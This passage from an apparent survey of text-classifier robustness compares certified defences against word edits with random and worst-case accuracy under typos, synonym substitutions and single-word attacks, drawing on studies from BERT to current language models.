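| SpamAssassin, AdaptDel | 97.73 | 6.25 | 38.8 |
| SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ | 96.93 | 12.35 | 72.7 |
| LUN, fixed rate | 98.20 | 4.94 | 37.7 |
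| LUN, AdaptDel | 97.88 | 5.65 | 38.9 |
| LUN, AdaptDel+ | 95.09 | 10.69 | 66.9 |

*AdaptDel* reports that the two methods raised the mean radius by more than 50% on average and the median number of texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points in the table.

Each value in the last column is also a point on a curve of certified accuracy against the size of the covered set. With the fixed rate on SpamAssassin, the curve starts at the clean accuracy of 97.81% and is still at about 50% for sets of 10³⁸·⁷ texts. It must reach zero soon afterwards, since no email can have a radius above six. With AdaptDel+, the curve starts at 96.93% and falls to 50% at 10⁷²·⁷ texts.

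Much of that gain comes from deleting more words, whether or not the rate adapts to length. With a fixed rate of 95%, CERT-ED covered a median of 10⁶⁷ texts on SpamAssassin and 10⁶¹·⁴ on LUN. AdaptDel+ covered five to six orders of magnitude more, but its clean accuracy on LUN was a point lower. Adapting the rate to length, with no other change, raised the mean radius by 14% to 24% over the fixed 90% rate on the three collections in the table.

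### Text-CRS and the cost of moving words

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, had earlier claimed the first certificates against inserting, deleting and reordering words, in addition to synonym substitution. They represent each edit as a change of word order combined with a change of embeddings. To certify insertions, they randomly shuffle the words and add noise to the embeddings, using 100,000 copies per text and 99.9% confidence. Their best certified accuracies averaged 90.2% across the four kinds of edit, three datasets and two models, compared with 91.22% for ordinary models on unedited text.

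These certificates set separate limits on the total distance words move and on how much the embeddings change. Huang, Marchant and colleagues converted the limits into numbers of edits and found that the certificates didn't guarantee safety against even one arbitrary insertion or deletion. In a text that fills a 50-word input, a word inserted at the front pushes 49 others along by one place. The method also counts the new word as moving 49 places from the end, which brings the total to 98. The largest total that Text-CRS can certify is 50, and only if the vote is unanimous. The same problem arises for any text of more than two words that fills the input.

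An insertion near the end moves fewer words, so Text-CRS may cover it if the new word's embedding is close enough to that of the word it displaces. The certificates may still be correct despite the objection, but 90.2% is not the share of texts that are safe from any one-word edit, and it can't be compared with certified accuracy under CERT-ED.

### Cost, confidence and the choice of unit

CERT-ED runs the network 1,000 times to choose a label and another 4,000 times to certify it. On a data-centre graphics processor, this took from 2.4 seconds per text on AG News to 5.8 seconds on SatNews. RanMASK took longer, 4.0 to 17.8 seconds, because its masked copies are as long as the original text. AdaptDel+ took about two seconds per text, plus 8 to 12 hours of calibration for each dataset.

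At the 95% confidence level, sampling has up to a 5% chance of producing an invalid certificate for a given text. The guarantee applies to the exact vote over all possible fragments, but a deployed classifier that samples 1,000 copies may still choose the wrong label when edits bring the vote close to a tie.

All these tests treat whatever stands between two spaces as a word, so misspelling a word is one edit, however many letters change. Changing "astounding" to "asto nding" takes two edits, a substitution and an insertion, and joining two words also takes two. An adversary who misspells or splits a word in every sentence will soon exceed the radius. On AG News, an attack that misspells words lowered the accuracy of CERT-ED with a 90% deletion rate from 92.0% to 56.9%, and that of undefended RoBERTa from 94.5% to 43.5%. Both accuracies under attack may be too high, because the researchers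 counted attacks that ran out of time as failures.

A single character edit, including adding or removing a space, amounts to at most two word edits, so a word radius of two also protects against any one character edit. At 80% deletion, CERT-ED had a clean accuracy of 93.33% on AG News and a median radius of two, so about half of the items or more were safe from every single-character edit, with high probability. LipsLev, a deterministic method, certified 38.80% of items against the same edits, using a much smaller network with a clean accuracy of 74.80%.

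Deletion could also be applied to characters, and the formula for the radius would then count character edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues mention this option but tested only word deletion. Deleting 90% of a text's words still leaves whole words that indicate its topic, but deleting 90% of its letters leaves hardly any whole words. Lower deletion rates would preserve more of the spelling, but at 60% or 70% even a unanimous vote certifies only one edit.

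## Random edits compared with the worst edits, from BERT to current language models

Most misspellings, such as "sern" for "seen", are accidents rather than edits chosen to mislead a classifier, so worst-case accuracy may be a poor measure of how well a system handles everyday text. The usual alternative is average accuracy under random edits, which is the share of randomly edited copies that the classifier labels correctly. This average can stay high even when a few chosen edits make the model fail almost every time.

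### How the two measures come apart

Let qᵢ be the harmful share for test text i, the fraction of texts in its perturbation space that the classifier gets wrong. Then, for N test texts,

average accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × Σ qᵢ

Worst-case accuracy counts a text as correct only if qᵢ = 0, so a single harmful copy makes the text a failure even when that copy hardly changes the average.

The next table uses an error rate invented for illustration. It assumes that the classifier has a 0.1% chance of mislabelling each edited text, independently of the others, so average accuracy is 99.9%. The three sizes are those of the largest SST spaces in the 2019 experiments for one synonym, one typo and two typos.

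| Texts in the space | Chance of at least one failure | Possible worst-case accuracy without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 5% | 95.1% to 99.9% |
| 206 | 19% | 79.4% to 99.9% |
| 21,116 | almost 100% | 0% to 99.9% |

The middle column is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for n texts. The last column is based on the same 99.9% average, but the errors can fall anywhere. The share of test texts that fail can then range from 0.1%, if the errors cover every copy of those texts, to 20.6%, if each failing text has only one harmful copy out of 206.

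A classifier's errors on edited copies of the same text are correlated, because the copies share nearly all their words. It may fail on many copies if it was almost undecided about the original text, but on none if its margin was wide. In a word-level model, nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" produce the same unknown symbol, so they have the same effect on the prediction. For the same average error rate, more texts therefore have no failures than if the errors were independent. Worst-case accuracy can still fall a long way, and exhaustive testing of a small character-level network put it at 10.3%.

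Errors also carry over from one budget to the next. Suppose that one typo, out of 205 possible ones, makes the classifier mislabel a sentence whatever else is misspelt. The classifier is right on 99.5% of the sentence's copies with up to one typo, 99.0% with up to two and 98.5% with up to three, because few random copies contain the harmful typo. But the sentence already counts as a worst-case failure at a budget of one. Average accuracy can therefore decline slowly, almost in a straight line, after worst-case accuracy has collapsed.

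Random testing is also inefficient for finding rare failures. If one text out of 21,116 is harmful, a tester needs about 63,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many runs as testing every text once.

### Measuring both on the same classifiers

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the worst case and the harmful share for a BiLSTM and the 110-million-parameter version of BERT. The datasets are IMDB, SNLI and MR, the last of which is a collection of film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The adversary may replace a word with one of up to five near-synonyms, and on SNLI it may change only the second sentence.

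The worst-case test tried every combination of up to four substitutions on 200 test texts sampled from each collection. The table gives the percentage of texts on which no combination caused an error.

| Collection and model | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BiLSTM | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| MR, BERT | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.4 | 68.0 | 54.5 | not run |
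| IMDB, BERT | 87.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | not run |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

The IMDB tests stopped at three words because proving one review safe with BERT already took almost two hours on average. The long reviews again withstood more edits than the short texts, although they have far more possible edited versions.

To estimate the harmful share, Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random variants of each of 1,000 texts, with up to a quarter of the words changed. An estimate from m draws is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − α if m is greater than ln(2/α) / (2ε²). For an error of at most 2.5 percentage points with 99.5% probability, that requires about 4,800 draws.

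BERT labelled more than nine in ten random variants correctly for 90.66% of IMDB reviews. Under the same limit on edits, the researchers' own attack found a variant that BERT mislabelled for 89.9% of the reviews it tried, replacing only 4.5 words on average. If the two samples of reviews are alike, about four in five reviews belong to both groups. The limit is a quarter of the words, about 53 in an average review, so a random variant can replace dozens of words without changing the label, even when four or five chosen synonyms would change it.

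Yang and colleagues report worst-case results at several edit limits, but they report the harmful share for random substitutions only at this one.

The two measures can also rank models differently. On SNLI, BERT did better than the BiLSTM under random substitutions but worse in the worst case at every budget. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rewordings a model misclassifies are ordinary mistakes, rare but spread throughout the possible wordings. A writer who picks synonyms roughly at random would rarely produce one. Real writers do not choose uniformly from a list of five synonyms, so they could produce them more or less often.

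Sampling also cannot rule out a harmful variant. If 5,000 random draws produce no error, a tester can be 95% confident that at most about 0.06% of the variants are harmful. Out of a trillion variants, about 600 million could still be harmful.

### Words that change many predictions on their own

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, looked for individual words that cause many failures. They tried each of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary in every position of every text in a sample. They scored each word by the share of correctly classified texts in which it changes the classifier's label from at least one position. The exact calculation took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for MR.

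On AG News, 95% of the words could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the texts, and the strongest 0.1%, about 30 words, could each change up to 38.7%. The corresponding figures for MR were 12.4% and 49.4%. The word "online", for example, repeatedly changed the label of business news to technology.

The average word, put in the most harmful position, changed the label of 9.1% of AG News items and 16.2% of MR sentences. An AG News item has 43 words on average, and a word may change the label in only one of those positions. A random word in a random position would therefore change an AG News label between about 0.2% and 9.1% of the time.

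An adversary chooses the word as well as the position. Xu and colleagues built an attack from the 50 strongest words and counted only altered texts that an automatic measure scored as close in meaning to the original. Replacing one word changed BERT's prediction on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of MR sentences. Human judges thought the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews, so some of the changed predictions were not errors.

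The vulnerability is concentrated in certain words, and probably in certain texts too. Almost any replacement word can change the label of some news items, as expected if a single word reveals the topic and the replacement removes that word. The most effective replacement words also add misleading evidence.

A defence can improve the average without improving the worst case. Training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on random replacements raised the estimated share of harmless word-and-text pairs in the MR test set from 72.7% to 78.1%. But it also raised the success rate of the single-word attack from 73.2% to 92.2%. On AG News, a method that included replacements chosen with gradients lowered the attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7%.

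### Random and chosen typos in 2026

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested both kinds of typo on Laya, a recent classifier that reads a text and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. They fine-tuned its multilingual version, which has 322 million parameters, to classify short commands to a digital assistant by what the user wants.

Random typos in 10% of the words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4% in Portuguese and to 94.9% in English. When an attack searched greedily for the most harmful typos, one typo changed the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, two changed it on 59%, and three on 77.5%. Results in English were similar.

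The comparison makes random typos look slightly less harmful than they are, because many commands contain none. If each word has a 10% chance of a typo, an eight-word command has no typos 43% of the time. Accuracy on the commands that did contain a typo probably fell by about five points, which is still far less than the 27.5% of decisions that one chosen typo changed.

Laya's probabilities did not indicate which decisions the attack could overturn. Half of the overturned decisions had started with a probability of at least 99.99%. With one letter missing, in "Open temprature", Laya classified a weather query as a request to play music.

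Even a small average loss can matter when software acts on such decisions. Brom and Weigang set a confidence threshold on clean text so that at least 95% of decisions above the threshold would be right. They then added a mixture of typos, swapped words and missing accents and punctuation, with typos in 10% of the words. The fine-tuned model missed the 95% target in 97% of trials in English and in all trials in Portuguese. Jev 1.13, a commercial model available only over the internet, lost 1.1 to 1.4 points of accuracy under random typos, but it often missed the target under the mixture. Brom and Weigang did not test Jev on typos chosen to make it fail.

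Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, found still smaller effects on about 200 short reviews. DistilBERT's predictions stayed the same for all of the reviews after synonym replacement and for 98.5% after a typo. By contrast, in the 2024 tests described earlier, one character edit, chosen to cause an error, made the larger BERT misclassify 64% of SST sentences.

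A model can keep the same prediction after an edit and still be wrong. DistilBERT labelled a sentence about a "disjointed, haphazard script" positive, and changing "breathe" to "brethe" switched the label to negative, which seems more accurate. The model also changed its prediction only 28.5% of the time when an inserted negation should have reversed the sentiment. Some of these negations made little sense, but a model that doesn't respond to "not" will look stable in tests where the prediction should stay the same.

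### Accuracy and output as the rate rises

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested several kinds of edit at increasing rates on the same language models. They edited a fixed share of the characters or words in 300 Wikipedia passages and used GPT-2 to continue each one. The table shows how much the continuation changed, measured as the Levenshtein distance between the continuations of the edited and clean passages, divided by the length of the longer continuation. A value of 0 means no change.

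| Edit | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos, share of characters | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 |
| Random characters, share of characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Synonyms, share of words | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 |
| Random words, share of words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 |

Typos in 5% of the characters changed the output almost as much as replacing half of the words with synonyms. Raising the typo rate from 5% to 50% had less additional effect than the first 5%. These results are for generated text, not classification accuracy, so a continuation can change completely even when the model would still label the passage correctly.

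Chan and colleagues also compared random tokens with tokens that a HotFlip-style search chose for the same positions. With 5% of tokens replaced, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's output change from 0.18 to 0.25, and with 30% replaced, from 0.57 to 0.64. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters gave almost the same figures, and the chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested. The gap is modest partly because the search chose only the replacements, and an attacker who also chose the positions could do more harm.

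Current language models lose relatively little accuracy under random typos. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with edits at different intensities. At high intensity, edits lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall. Keyboard typos lowered it the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points, while missing accents and apostrophes had a smaller effect. Larger models of the same family lost less accuracy. More edits of the same kind did not always cause a larger loss, since Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters lost less accuracy under heavy typos than under light ones.

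*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and performance fell at each step. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in many languages, the Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50 points to about 45 at the 10% rate. Performance fell less on simpler classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, than on tasks that require reasoning.

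Context helps explain why so many typos do no harm. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, sorted the inner letters of every word in a large collection of British English. Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words became identical to another word, as "form" and "from" do. Given the rest of the sentence, BERT picked the right word 96.58% of the time. The rest of the sentence had no typos in that test, so context would help less at high typo rates, when neighbouring words are also damaged.

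Word replacements reduce performance less if they keep the meaning. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a classifier that labels medical articles by type, such as "randomised controlled trial". They replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the drugs, diseases and similar terms that should not affect the article's type. Performance fell as they replaced more terms, and it fell faster with a different drug or disease than with a synonym.

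In their most extreme test, Ming and colleagues replaced every such term with a different one and also inserted, deleted or swapped random words. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. The classifier also lost 25.4% of the labels it had correctly assigned to the original articles, a larger loss than the drop in F1 suggests. Replacing these terms with general markers such as "disorder" in half of the training articles reduced that figure to 20.6% without lowering F1 on clean text.

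Synonym substitution can harm a language model's reliability more than typos do, as it did in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), where a model marked students' answers. Some of the substitutions changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model may have been right to mark those answers differently.

### Why equal rates are not equal disturbances

If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words will contain at least one error, whereas editing 10% of the words affects only that 10%.

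Tokenizers widen the difference. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, substituting one character changed the token sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a word. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tended to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that use smaller units.

Sentence-embedding models turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. Deleting 10% of the words lowered nine such models' scores on a sentence-similarity test to 87–89% of the clean level, and deleting 30% lowered them to 63–65%. Randomly changing 10% of the characters lowered the scores at least as much as deleting 30% of the words did, to 51–63% of the clean level.

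Comparing word and character edits that change the same number of tokens would also be unfair. For the same amount of change in the token sequence, a word edit moved the embedding about three times as far as a character edit, probably because losing a word removes more meaning than misspelling one.

Models that read characters directly avoid the part of the damage that the tokenizer causes. The same researchers gave CANINE, a character-level model, and three subword models the same further training. With 10% of the characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of the words missing, all four models kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage applies to random noise, and an adversary can still search for the misspelling that most harms a character-level model.

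Training on noisy text also helps larger models. It raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on noisy SST sentences by 5 points at a 10% noise rate, 6 points at 20% and 19 points at 30%, without lowering its accuracy on clean sentences. In the embedding models, however, training on character noise improved robustness only to character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise slowed the decline under character noise just as well and preserved robustness to missing words.
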